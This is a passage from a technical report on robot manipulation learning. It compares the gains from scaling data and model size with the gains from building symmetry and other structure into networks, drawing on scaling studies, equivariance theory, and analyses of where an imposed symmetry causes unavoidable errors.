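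These results support collecting data over redesigning the model, if the data varies in the right way. They don't show that more data would help as much with every kind of shift. The training places differed in lighting, background and clutter together, so the exponent can't be attributed to any one of them. The camera was mounted on the gripper, so nobody tested the effect of moving a camera on a tripod. Each fit also rests on six data points. The fit for the mouse task implies that reaching a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects, about 37 times as many as the team had. The team didn't test that prediction.

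Extra parameters helped only in the vision component, where they raised the water-pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90. Enlarging the component that generates actions did not help, and the largest version scored slightly worse than the smallest. Pretraining mattered even more than size, since the same large vision component scored only 0.03 when trained from scratch. An engineer who wants to know whether a larger model would help should therefore test the parts separately.

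Other kinds of variety can be less useful. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) took three samples of equal size from a collection of over a million robot recordings. Training on a sample from a few settings led to an average score of 0.33 on later tasks, compared with 0.36 for a sample of the tasks most relevant to the test and 0.46 for a sample across the whole collection. The broad sample did best even though only 59.2% of its recordings contained the skills in the test, compared with 71.1% for the task-relevant sample.

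Shi and colleagues also found that recordings from several types of robot weren't essential for transfer to a new one. Differences between human demonstrators could make learning harder. Two people may move an arm along the same path at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting examples of how far to move next. A method that removed the differences in speed improved performance by 15%, the same gain as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. The method changes how the system models motion, and the result fits the claim that better assumptions can reduce the data required.

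### More data with the same shortcut

A policy can learn the wrong rule even from a large dataset. If every blue object in the demonstrations is a star, the instruction "grasp the blue star" doesn't show whether the colour or the shape identifies the target. Relying on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere is called shortcut learning, and adding more demonstrations with blue stars doesn't prevent it.

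*Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) created such pairings in simulation to test which cues robot policies rely on. For example, a policy trained on a blue star and a red cup was told to grasp a blue cup when only the original two objects were present. If it reached for the star, it was following colour, and if it reached for the cup, it was following shape. In all six models tested, colour accounted for 59% to 79% of the attempts that fell into one of these two groups. Size and the verb in the instruction had little effect on most of the models.

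Qi and colleagues then chose demonstrations that varied the neglected parts of the instruction. When all five parts varied, policies trained on 400 of these demonstrations did better than policies trained on 800 chosen by other methods. In one test of verbs and sizes on π0.5, however, the approach did worse than random selection, scoring 51% compared with 68%. The researchers suggest that size is hard to learn because it depends on comparing objects. But random selection used the same model and the same number of demonstrations, so the architecture can't fully explain the low score.

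To collect data this way, someone has to know which factors matter and vary them separately, which supports Brooks's point about the human knowledge in training sets.

### What the largest systems show

Companies have now trained robot models on far more data than university teams can collect. Their results are the best available evidence for scale, but they are self-reported, and few isolate the effect of a particular change in conditions.

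Generalist AI trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and said in 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours a week. The company fits a power law relating the amount of pretraining data to the model's error in predicting the next action, which does not show how often the robot would fail after a change in conditions. It also reports that more pretraining raised success rates in blind comparisons on real robots, with the best versions reaching up to 99% on some tasks after over 550 hours of additional training on the task. It concluded from its experiments that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. Generalist AI says that GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, which was trained on half a million hours, "does not solve all tasks".

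*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) comes closer to the test described above because it measures success on real robots in unfamiliar rooms. The final model learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers, but a limited computing budget restricted the scaling experiment to about 20,000 hours. The team pretrained versions of a model with about 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of those 20,000 hours. Every version then received the same further training on robot data before attempting four household tasks. The model succeeded 26% of the time with no pretraining on actions, 53% with an eighth of the data, about 69% with half and 75% with all of it.

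More than half of the rise from 26% to 75% therefore came from the first 2,500 hours. After that, the failure rate fell from 47% to 31% to 25%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.3. If the trend continued, halving the failure rate would take about ten times as much data. Cutting it from 25% to 5% would take about 200 times as much, or 4 million hours. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI reported, collecting that data would take nearly eight years.

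This forecast is rough. The shoe-storage scores of 58%, 75% and 92% look like 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12, which suggests there were few trials. An unfamiliar room also changes many things at once, so the exponent for a moved camera alone could be quite different.

The paper concludes that data is the main bottleneck because dataset size affected prediction error more than model size did. The robot trials don't clearly support that ranking. With the data held at 20,000 hours, success rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as the model grew from 2.6 to 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters. Quadrupling the parameters therefore cut failures from 39% to 21%, while quadrupling the data, from an eighth to half of the dataset, cut them from 47% to 31%. Larger models also use more computation per training step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count. For an owner who has data but can't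 easily collect more, a larger model may be worth trying.

The scaling experiment also doesn't test scale without built-in structure. The system expresses each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position and orientation, and aligns the gripper's coordinate frame across all robots, so that similar movements have similar numbers on different robots. The experiment didn't include a version without this way of representing movement, so its contribution is unknown.

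Even at this scale, unfamiliar conditions remain difficult. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded in 17% of trials in the part of the RoboDojo simulation benchmark that changes objects and layouts, about twice the rate of the next best system. Its average across the whole benchmark was 13.9%. ChinaTalk reported a much higher 64.9% for Fable 5.2, which suggests that general-purpose training can transfer to robots, although the two figures may come from different versions of the test. A single score for a general model also doesn't show how success changes with model size, so we can't tell from it whether a larger model would fix a particular failure.

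### Whether a new task is really new

Developers also claim that scale lets robots combine old skills to do new tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. Its training data includes failed attempts, videos of people and recordings from many robots. Labels give the speed and quality of each attempt and mark mistakes, so the model can learn from a poor demonstration without copying it. At run time, a separate image model can supply pictures of what the scene should look like after the next step.

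One prominent example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the robot fails to do alone but can do when a person gives it step-by-step instructions. Physical Intelligence, the company that built the model, found only two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some material from a public dataset. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that in this material an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. That is very close to the supposedly new task. The company calls the episodes "quite different" and argues that generalisation means recombining familiar pieces. It concedes that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data.

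If success depends on similar episodes in the training data, more data will help with the situations it happens to cover and may do nothing for the rest. A scaling test should therefore keep the change being tested out of the training data, or state how much of it the data contains. Shirt folding meets this standard better than the sweet potato task. According to The Decoder, the model folded T-shirts on a pair of UR5e arms in 80% of attempts with no folding data from that robot, though it had seen folding on others.

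The experiments on π0.7 also show that adding data can hurt performance. As the team added more but worse recordings, performance fell without the quality labels but kept improving with them. The benefit of scale here depended on labels that people had to supply. Labeling adds to the cost of data, which is already high because, as Potter notes, only a fraction of the recordings made by remote control are useful for training.

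### A theorem about what robust agents must learn

A result from causal theory helps explain why both sides of the dispute can be partly right. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. A causal model records what influences what, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. The theorem holds for any training method or architecture.

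An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal such a model. A warehouse robot sees a dark patch on the floor. It loses 2 points if it slows down, and 10 if it carries on and the patch is wet, so slowing down is better when the chance of water exceeds 20%. Suppose someone dries a known share of the patches and the robot always makes the best choice. If 40% were wet originally, the robot will stop slowing down once half of them have been dried, because 40% × 0.5 = 20%. An observer who sees when the robot changes its behaviour can work out the original 40% without looking inside the network.

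Painting the floor makes it dark without making it wet, so a robot that merely associates darkness with water will slow down for no reason. To choose correctly under both changes, the robot's policy must reflect that water darkens the floor, not the reverse. With enough such changes, the observer can reconstruct all the causes and probabilities that matter to the task.

The theorem therefore requires the trained model to have structure, but that structure doesn't have to be built in. Training on varied data might produce it, or an engineer might write part of it by hand. The theorem doesn't estimate how many demonstrations training would need to produce the structure, or guarantee that a particular training method will produce it.

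Most robots also need much less causal knowledge than the theorem describes. A robot that only has to cope with a moved camera doesn't need a causal model of all its surroundings, so failing under one shift doesn't show that it lacks causal knowledge in general. The 2024 result covers only decisions that don't alter the conditions they depend on. For example, slowing down doesn't change whether the floor is wet, but robots that push and lift things do change the conditions they act on. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends the argument to agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

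## Building a symmetry into the network and pricing what it saves

Symmetry is a good case for comparing structure that a network learns from data with structure that a designer builds in, because mathematicians can say exactly which functions a symmetry rules out. Researchers can also train networks with and without the built-in symmetry on the same task and compare the resources each needs.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

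Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table and a network plans a grasp from the image. For one mug, it puts the gripper 10 cm to the right of the table's centre and 5 cm above it in the image, turns the fingers to 30° and opens them 4 cm. Someone then rotates the scene a quarter turn anticlockwise about the centre. The correct grasp is now 5 cm to the left of the centre and 10 cm above it in the image, at 120°, with the fingers still 4 cm apart.

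The four quarter turns form a group, which is a set of transformations where doing two in a row always gives a member of the set, one member (here, the turn by 0°) changes nothing, and some member undoes each one. The group of all rotations is infinite, and a larger group called E(3) contains every rotation, shift and mirror reflection of three-dimensional space.

A function is invariant under a group if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, f(gx) = f(x). The finger opening should be invariant, while the gripper's position and angle should be equivariant, f(gx) = g f(x). In the second equation, g moves the pixels of an image on the left side, but rotates a position and adds 90° to an angle on the right. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use separate symbols for these two actions, f(φ(g)x) = ψ(g)f(x). Invariance is the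 special case in which ψ(g) leaves the output unchanged.

### How shared weights enforce the rule

A small network layer is enough to show the mechanism. Its four inputs, x₁ to x₄, measure how much of the mug's handle appears in each quarter of the overhead image, with the quarters numbered anticlockwise. Its four outputs, y₁ to y₄, are scores for approaching the mug from each quarter. An ordinary layer has a separate weight for each input-output pair, so this one would have 16 weights.

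A quarter turn moves the contents of quarter 1 into quarter 2, those of quarter 2 into quarter 3, and so on. The scores should move round in the same way. For that to happen, the weight that connects input 1 to score 2 must equal the weight that connects input 2 to score 3, because the turn carries one pair onto the other. Applying this to every pair leaves four different weights, a, b, c and d:

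y₁ = a x₁ + b x₂ + c x₃ + d x₄

y₂ = a x₂ + b x₃ + c x₄ + d x₁

y₃ = a x₃ + b x₄ + c x₁ + d x₂

y₄ = a x₄ + b x₁ + c x₂ + d x₃

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −1, the input (3, 0, 1, 0) gives the scores (6, −2, 2, 2). After a quarter turn, the input is (0, 3, 0, 1) and the scores are (2, 6, −2, 2), which are the old scores moved round by one place. The same happens for any values of a, b, c and d, so the network satisfies the rule before training starts, and training can't change that.

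Real networks stack many layers, with a simple nonlinear function between them, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Since that function treats every score alike, moving the scores round before applying it gives the same result as moving them afterward. And if two layers each satisfy the rule, so does the pair: f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g f₁(x)) = g f₂(f₁(x)). Convolution works the same way, with shifts across the image in place of quarter turns.

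For infinite groups, designers can't list every transformation and tie the weights accordingly. Instead, they usually give the network quantities that rotate in a known way, such as vectors, and restrict it to operations that preserve this behavior. For example, the network can add two vectors or scale one by an amount that depends only on its length.

Averaging offers a way to make an existing network equivariant. An engineer runs it on every transformed copy of the input, transforms each answer back, and takes the mean:

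f̄(x) = average over g of g⁻¹ f(gx).

For quarter turns, this takes four runs of the network instead of one. Elesedy and Zaidi show that applying the same average to a matrix of weights makes the matrix equivariant. In the example above, that would replace the 16 weights with four averages. Averaging outputs is riskier when several answers are correct, because the midpoint between two good grasps may be empty air.

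### Guarantees outside the training data

The rule holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. Let f* be the correct function, and suppose it has the same symmetry as the network. Then

f(gx) − f*(gx) = g[f(x) − f*(x)].

Rotations and reflections don't change lengths, so the network's error on a rotated or reflected input is the same size as its error on the original. If the network places the gripper 1 cm from the ideal point on an upright mug, it will also be 1 cm off on the turned mug, even if every mug in training faced the same way. An ordinary network trained on the same images has no such guarantee.

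Some inputs look the same after a transformation, and for these the rule fixes part of the answer. Take three bodies moving under each other's gravity, with all their positions and velocities in one horizontal plane. Let R be the reflection that swaps up and down across that plane. It leaves this starting state s unchanged, so Rs = s. If the model is equivariant under R, then

f(s) = f(Rs) = R f(s).

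The predicted state is therefore its own mirror image, which requires every predicted height and vertical velocity to be zero. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the predicted motion never leaves the plane. This holds at any distance from the training data, and even for an untrained model, whose prediction would be planar but otherwise useless.

The group has to include reflections for this to work. From two arrows in the plane, a network can compute their cross product, an arrow at right angles to both. The cross product turns correctly under every rotation, so a network equivariant only under rotations may add it to a velocity and send a body out of the plane. Equivariance under R rules this out, because R leaves the two arrows unchanged, so the network would compute the same cross product when it should have flipped from pointing up to pointing down.

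In *Why Model Design Still Matters in the Age of Scale*, Nima Keivan (2026) trained several small networks, each with about 37,000 parameters, on 100,000 simulated three-body trajectories. A graph network, which passes messages between pairs of bodies, performed over ten times better than the others. The others included a transformer, the general-purpose design behind language models. He then trained a million-parameter transformer on several times as much data and compared it with a 60,000-parameter graph network. The transformer did more than twice as well on new trajectories like those in training, but when the bodies started in a plane, it wrongly predicted motion out of the plane.

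The result shows that the transformer had not learned the reflection symmetry exactly, despite its low error on familiar cases. Random starts in three dimensions almost never lie exactly in a plane, so the training data would have contained few if any planar examples. The result doesn't show that the graph network would have done better, because Keivan reports the planar test only for the transformer. He describes the graph network's built-in structure only as pairwise message-passing, which doesn't by itself guarantee symmetry under rotation or reflection. A graph network could also drift out of the plane if it feeds raw coordinates into its messages, but not if it moves each body only along the lines joining it to the others, because those lines all lie in the plane.

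This failure can be repaired without a new design, although Keivan presents it as a reason to care about a model's design. The repair is to average the transformer with its mirror image, which gives ½[f(s) + R f(Rs)]. For a planar start, the heights in the two terms have opposite signs and cancel exactly. The repair doubles the computation for each prediction, and someone has to know which plane to reflect in.

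The same guarantee can keep a policy from choosing between equivalent options. Suppose two identical mugs stand at equal distances to the left and right of a gripper. A left-right reflection leaves the scene unchanged, so an equivariant policy that always gives a single answer must choose a motion that is its own mirror image, and it reaches between the mugs. To choose one mug, it needs an extra input or a random choice.

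### How many examples a symmetry is worth

Until 2021, most theory on this question gave only upper limits on the error. A smaller upper limit for the equivariant model suggests a benefit, but it doesn't rule out that an ordinary model does just as well in practice. Elesedy and Zaidi proved that the benefit exists and calculated its size.

Their most general result applies to any predictor f, linear or not. Replacing f with its averaged version f̄ lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean squared size of f − f̄, the part of f that violates the symmetry. The proof is a form of Pythagoras' theorem, with the symmetric and asymmetric parts at right angles. The result assumes that the correct function has the symmetry, that inputs are equally likely in every orientation, and that the label noise is independent of the inputs and averages zero.

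For linear models they also give the gain as a function of the amount of data. Suppose the inputs have d components drawn from a normal distribution, the outputs have k, the noise in each output has variance σ², and n is the number of examples. If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the ordinary least-squares fit reduces its expected error by

σ² (dk − q) / (n − d − 1),

where dk is the number of weights in an unrestricted linear layer and q is the number left free by the symmetry. The layer with four quarters has dk = 16 and q = 4. With 25 examples, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 16σ²/20, or 0.8σ², on top of the noise. Averaging removes 12σ²/20 and leaves 0.2σ². The ordinary fit would need 85 examples to do as well.

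In that example the data saving approaches a factor of four, which is the size of the group. Other symmetries save much less. Elesedy and Zaidi consider a reflection that flips the sign of the first of d input components and leaves the rest unchanged. An invariant linear function can't use the flipped component, so the symmetry removes one of the d weights. With 100 components, it would cut the error by 1%.

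More flexible models gain more from the same symmetry. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and penalises rough functions. They find an error proportional to

(σ² V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here s measures how smooth the correct function is, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the input space after merging all inputs that the group relates to each other. A finite group divides V by the number of its members, so each example counts as that many examples. With the four quarter turns, 500 demonstrations would count as 2,000. The paper also proves that no other method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

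A continuous group lowers the dimension d, which also changes the exponent. In one of their examples, the input is a cloud of m points in space, so it has 3m dimensions. Ignoring the cloud's position and orientation removes six of them, three for shifts and three for rotations. For four points, the dimension falls from 12 to 6. If s is 12, the exponent rises from 0.67 to 0.8, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 times the data instead of 32. For 100 points, the dimension falls only from 300 to 294. If s is 300, the same cut in error takes about 31 times the data instead of 32, so the saving almost disappears.

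Robots rarely meet all the conditions behind these figures. The theorem applies to kernel ridge regression on a bounded space without edges, where the function being learned is exactly invariant. Robot motions usually have to be equivariant instead, and few networks' training closely resembles kernel regression. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), which studies similar kernel methods, finds that the gain reaches the full size of the group only as the dataset becomes very large. All three papers also measure error on new inputs from the training distribution and compare the symmetric model with one trained without augmentation.

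### What the same accuracy costs in computation

Sutton's objection to built-in symmetry concerns large scale, where a network may learn the symmetry anyway. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) tests this on simulations of 3 to 10 rigid objects falling and colliding. The objects' surfaces are made of small triangles. The network receives the triangles' positions at two moments and predicts where their corners will be at a third. The 400,000 simulated trajectories were enough to train most of the models without repeating data.

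They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant under E(3). The two have similar overall designs, so most of the difference between them comes from the symmetry. The ordinary transformer also has some built-in structure, because both networks treat the triangles as an unordered set and must move each object as a rigid whole.

The team trained both kinds of network with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations) and looked for the best balance of model size and training length at each budget. They then fitted power laws to the lowest squared error for a budget C:

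ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, these give errors of 1.54 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.79 × 10⁻⁵. Halving the squared error sounds impressive, but it reduces the typical distance between a predicted corner and the true one by only about 30%. The difference in cost is larger, because both curves are shallow. To find the budget at which the ordinary network matches the equivariant one, set the two errors equal:

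1.03 / C^0.268 = 0.79 × 10⁻⁵, which gives C ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

The ordinary network therefore needs about 12 times as much computation. On the central fits, this multiple falls as the budget grows, from about 21 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to about 9 at 10¹⁹. Sutton's thesis predicts that the ordinary network will eventually pull ahead. If the trend continued, it would do so near 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study.

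But the data don't establish that the ordinary network needs a smaller multiple of the equivariant network's computation as budgets grow. The 95% intervals for the two exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely. If both exponents were 0.25 and the equivariant network always had half the error, the ordinary one would need 2⁴ = 16 times as much computation at every budget, and the curves would never meet. Brehmer and colleagues describe the advantage as roughly constant over the range they tested. The multiples at the two largest budgets also depend on extending the ordinary network's curve past 10¹⁹, where they took no measurements.

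A second reason for caution is that FLOPs don't directly measure training time. Graphics processors are most efficient at large, uniform matrix multiplications, and the equivariant network uses many smaller operations. In these experiments, two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. In the worst case, a twelvefold saving in FLOPs would shrink to a saving of about a fifth in training time. Brehmer and colleagues think better software, which has yet to be written, could recover much of the loss.

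Comparing models by parameter count would be misleading too, because the equivariant network performs about 61 operations per parameter for each triangle it trains on, and the ordinary one about 6. According to the fits, extra computation should go mostly into longer training for the ordinary network and mostly into a larger model for the equivariant one.

To measure the saving in data, the team held computation at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of unique data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead was much larger on small datasets, but data augmentation eliminated it there. The ordinary network matched the equivariant one when it trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset, with each scene shifted and turned differently on every pass. On the largest dataset, where the network saw every scene only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network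 was still ahead. Someone with few recordings but plenty of computation can therefore get the data saving from augmentation, but the saving in computation seems to require the equivariant architecture.

### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much stronger effect in chemistry. Their networks take the positions and types of a molecule's atoms and predict the molecule's energy, which is invariant under rotation, and the force on each atom, which is equivariant. They trained four designs on up to 34 million examples. The table gives each design's scaling exponents, where higher is better.

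| Network | How it handles rotation | Data | Parameters | FLOPs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in rule | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| eSEN | Finer descriptions of direction than arrows | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

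The unconstrained network needs about nine times as much data to halve its error, while eSEN needs 2.5 times as much. eSEN also keeps its advantage when training is measured in hours on one type of graphics processor. According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network would need about 33 times as long to match one hour of eSEN's training, and about 460 times as long to match ten hours. The second figure is far outside the tested range, so it is not a forecast, but the multiple is clearly growing, whereas Brehmer's was flat or falling.

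Augmentation didn't close this gap. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network began to overfit and its FLOPs exponent was 0.10. Rotating the molecules restored it to 0.14, the same as with fresh data but still well below eSEN's 0.38. A training penalty for violating the symmetry left the exponent almost unchanged and multiplied the compute needed for training by six. Averaging predictions over rotated copies at test time lowered the error by a constant factor, but the benefit soon levelled off.

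The two studies' findings on augmentation are largely compatible, because they address different questions. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation and asked how much unique data each network needed, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh asked how fast the error fell as computation grew. Both sets of results are consistent with augmentation making up for scarce data without helping the network use computation more efficiently.

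The two studies disagree about whether symmetry changes the exponent, and their choice of networks may explain much of the disagreement. Brehmer and colleagues compared two similar transformers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh couldn't train ordinary transformers stably on their task, so they used a simpler message-passing network as the baseline. Its accuracy got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant designs kept improving up to 12 or 16 layers. Their four networks also differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, considers four atoms at a time, which might help regardless of how it treats rotation. Their one comparison within a single design gave eSEN a finer description of direction, which raised its FLOPs exponent from 0.35 to 0.40. Both versions were fully equivariant, so the improvement came from richer geometric features and not from adding a symmetry.

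The theory of sample savings supports the same conclusion. A molecule with n atoms has 3n position coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them. As in the example with 100 points, removing so few dimensions should barely change the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh recognise that the theory doesn't match the results and call for a new one. Until there is one, it is reasonable to guess that much of the gain comes from features that happen to suit atomic forces.

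The tasks also differ. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network can represent free flight and gravity with very little computation, but needs as much ordinary computation as any other network to detect collisions precisely. If so, symmetry helps most with the easy part of the problem, and its advantage could shrink once the remaining errors come mainly from collisions. Atomic forces don't change as abruptly as forces in a collision, and the direction of one atom from another matters everywhere. Running both sets of networks on both tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the networks and how much from the tasks, but nobody has done this.

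The collision study is the closer match for a robot that pushes and grasps things. It suggests a moderate reduction in computation, though slow software can cancel most of it. It gives no reason to expect the steep exponents found for molecules.

### The retreat from built-in symmetry

Some of the most successful molecular models have moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2021 system for predicting protein structures, built symmetry under rotations and shifts into the part that places atoms in space. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, DeepMind replaced that part with a transformer and trained it on augmented data. Chaitanya Joshi, a researcher who has worked on both kinds of network, explains the change in a 2025 essay, *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, saying that the new design is simpler, easier to scale, and extends naturally from proteins to other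 biological molecules.

Joshi's main argument is that chip designers have optimised graphics processors for the dense matrix multiplications that transformers use. He says the best equivariant networks are orders of magnitude slower to train. If a transformer can make many more passes over the data in the same time, it may end up more accurate even if it learns less from each pass. This weakens any comparison in FLOPs, including Brehmer's, because FLOPs don't measure training time. The argument is less effective against Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who measured training time directly and still found a large advantage for equivariant networks, though only on single processors and for models far smaller than AlphaFold.

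Joshi also argues that exact symmetry matters less for generating a structure than for predicting a quantity. AlphaFold 3 starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible molecule remains. If it turns two rotated copies of the same noise into different structures, both can be correct. A molecule's energy has only one correct value, so a model that predicts a different value when the molecule is rotated is wrong. He therefore expected equivariance to remain useful for simulating molecules and to gradually disappear from generative models. Many robot policies also generate one of several acceptable motions, so they may be closer to the generative case.

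Other researchers dispute both parts of this forecast. According to Joshi, Tim Duignan of the company Orbital Materials replied that networks without built-in symmetry can also learn the smooth energies that simulations need. Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam replied that equivariant generative models scale better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi answered that FLOPs or training time would be a fairer basis for comparison than parameter count.

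Bekkers also co-authored *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (Vadgama, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a study designed to isolate the effect of symmetry. The team built one architecture in which they could switch rotational symmetry on or off without changing anything else, and tested it on molecules, three-dimensional shapes and human motion. The symmetric versions did better when the symmetry suited the task, and making the less constrained versions wider narrowed the gap without closing it. Giving the network a fixed reference frame, which indicates how an object is oriented, also helped consistently. A network that strictly ignores orientation evidently loses useful information when the objects in a dataset normally stand the same way up.

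AlphaFold 3 is thus good evidence that a system can succeed without rotational symmetry in its architecture. But it doesn't show that designers can ignore symmetry, since somebody had to know which transformations to apply to the training data. The transformer also has one symmetry built in, because it treats its inputs as a set unless a designer adds information about their order.

Neither the scaling curves nor AlphaFold's accuracy measures robustness. Brehmer and colleagues tested their networks on new scenes from the same simulator with the same settings, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used new molecules from the same collection. Their curves show what it takes to reach a given error under the training conditions. Networks with equal errors under those conditions can still perform differently under others, as D'Amour's retrained networks did. Vadgama and colleagues cite 2023 work in which symmetries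 that networks had learned from data degraded quickly outside the training distribution.

In Brehmer's scenes, for example, gravity always points down. Tilting a whole scene by 40°, including the direction of gravity, would leave the equivariant network's error unchanged, because the network takes that direction as an input. The ordinary network was trained only on scenes turned about the vertical, so nothing guarantees its accuracy on a tilted one. The published curves can't show this difference because the test set contains no tilted scenes. If the objects became more slippery instead, neither network would have a guarantee, because no rotation, shift or reflection turns a rough surface into a smooth one.

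## Checking that the symmetry holds for the robot and its task

An equivariant network's guarantees are useful only if the correct behaviour has the same symmetry, so an engineer has to check the robot, its sensors and its task for that symmetry before building it into the network.

### What breaks a symmetry

Gravity breaks a task's symmetry under most rotations, but not under rotations about the vertical. *Canonical Policy* (2025) compared two versions of one policy on 12 simulated tasks, with 50 to 200 demonstrations each. The version with symmetry only about the vertical averaged 58.3% success, and the one with symmetry under every rotation averaged 56.0%, so the extra symmetry did little harm. Too little symmetry may matter more. In *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025), a policy with symmetry only about the vertical averaged 45%, 20% and 13% success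 as the scenes became more tilted. It had trained on 100 demonstrations from similarly tilted scenes, so the drop came from a mismatch of symmetry rather than a distribution shift, though steeper scenes may be harder for any policy.

An arm's joints can turn only so far, so an arm that easily grasps a mug in front of it may be unable to repeat the grasp after someone moves the mug a quarter turn around the arm's base.

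A camera that looks at the table from the side causes a different problem. *MirrorDuo* (2026) explains that the images are flat projections while the robot moves in three dimensions, so rotating an image only approximates rotating the scene. Mirroring works better because, if the camera sits on the robot's centre line and points straight ahead, the flipped image is exactly what the camera would see in the mirrored scene. *EquiBim* (2026), a method for two-armed robots, assumes that the image's horizontal axis matches the robot's sideways direction, an assumption that fails if someone turns the camera.

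Wear can also break a mirror symmetry. If it leaves the left motor weaker than the right, mirrored commands no longer produce mirrored motions. Some tasks are not mirror-symmetric either. A jar lid unscrews anticlockwise whichever hand turns it, so a mirror-equivariant robot that has learned to unscrew lids with its right hand will tighten them with its left.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

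In 2022 a group at Northeastern University gave names to the ways a network's symmetry can relate to the task. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, applied the names to whole tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, then defined them for each situation separately, because one task can contain a mixture. Let x be a situation the robot meets, f*(x) the right response, and g a transformation in the network's group. The equivariance is:

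- correct if the robot also meets gx, and f*(gx) = g f*(x);
- incorrect if the robot also meets gx, but f*(gx) ≠ g f*(x);
- extrinsic if the robot never meets gx.

A digit-reading network that ignores half turns gives examples of correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry. The symmetry is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 upside down, but incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, which is not a digit at all when turned upside down.

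### The error that no amount of training removes

Incorrect equivariance sets a calculable minimum error. A packing robot might have to put left gloves in box A and right gloves in box B. A mirror-invariant network must give the same answer for a left glove and its mirror image, which is a right glove, so it gets one of the two wrong. If gloves make up 30% of the items, and each view of a left glove is as common as its mirror image, the network misplaces at least 15% of all items, even if it places every other item correctly.

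When the two sides aren't equally common, the best the network can do is give the more common answer. For a mirror symmetry the floor is therefore

error ≥ sum over conflicting pairs of min(p(x), p(gx)),

where p is how often each situation occurs. With 24% left gloves and 6% right gloves, the floor is 6%. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues proves the general version for larger groups. Among all the situations that the group connects, the network can get only the most common answer right. For numerical outputs the floor is the variance of the correct answers. If a gripper should open 4 cm for an object and 6 cm for its equally common mirror image, the best invariant answer is 5 cm, which is always off by 1 cm.

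More data, computation or parameters can't lower this minimum error, because every function the network can represent has at least that much. An ordinary network doesn't have this limit, so here the unstructured policy can keep improving after the structured one levels off, which is the reverse of the ceiling claim at the start of the report.

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated arm with two jobs. The first, stacking a triangle on a cube, is the same task when mirrored. The second, pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, changes when mirrored, and a mirror-equivariant policy succeeds at it only half the time because it can't distinguish left from right. If stacking makes up a share c of the work, the policy's overall success rate can't exceed 0.5 + 0.5c. Its measured success stayed close to that limit as c varied, while an ordinary network's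 success hardly changed.

The error floor applies only if the transformed input occurs. With printed digits, the theory predicted 50% accuracy on 6s and 9s for a network that ignored quarter turns and reflections. The network scored 63% and 76%, probably because some fonts draw a 9 slightly differently from an upside-down 6. Robot images often contain similar clues, such as a wall visible on only one side, which turn an incorrect symmetry into an extrinsic one.

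### Why an extrinsic symmetry can help or harm

An extrinsic symmetry doesn't force the network to make errors, because it only determines the network's outputs on inputs that never occur. It can still affect learning, because it ties those outputs to the outputs on inputs that do occur.

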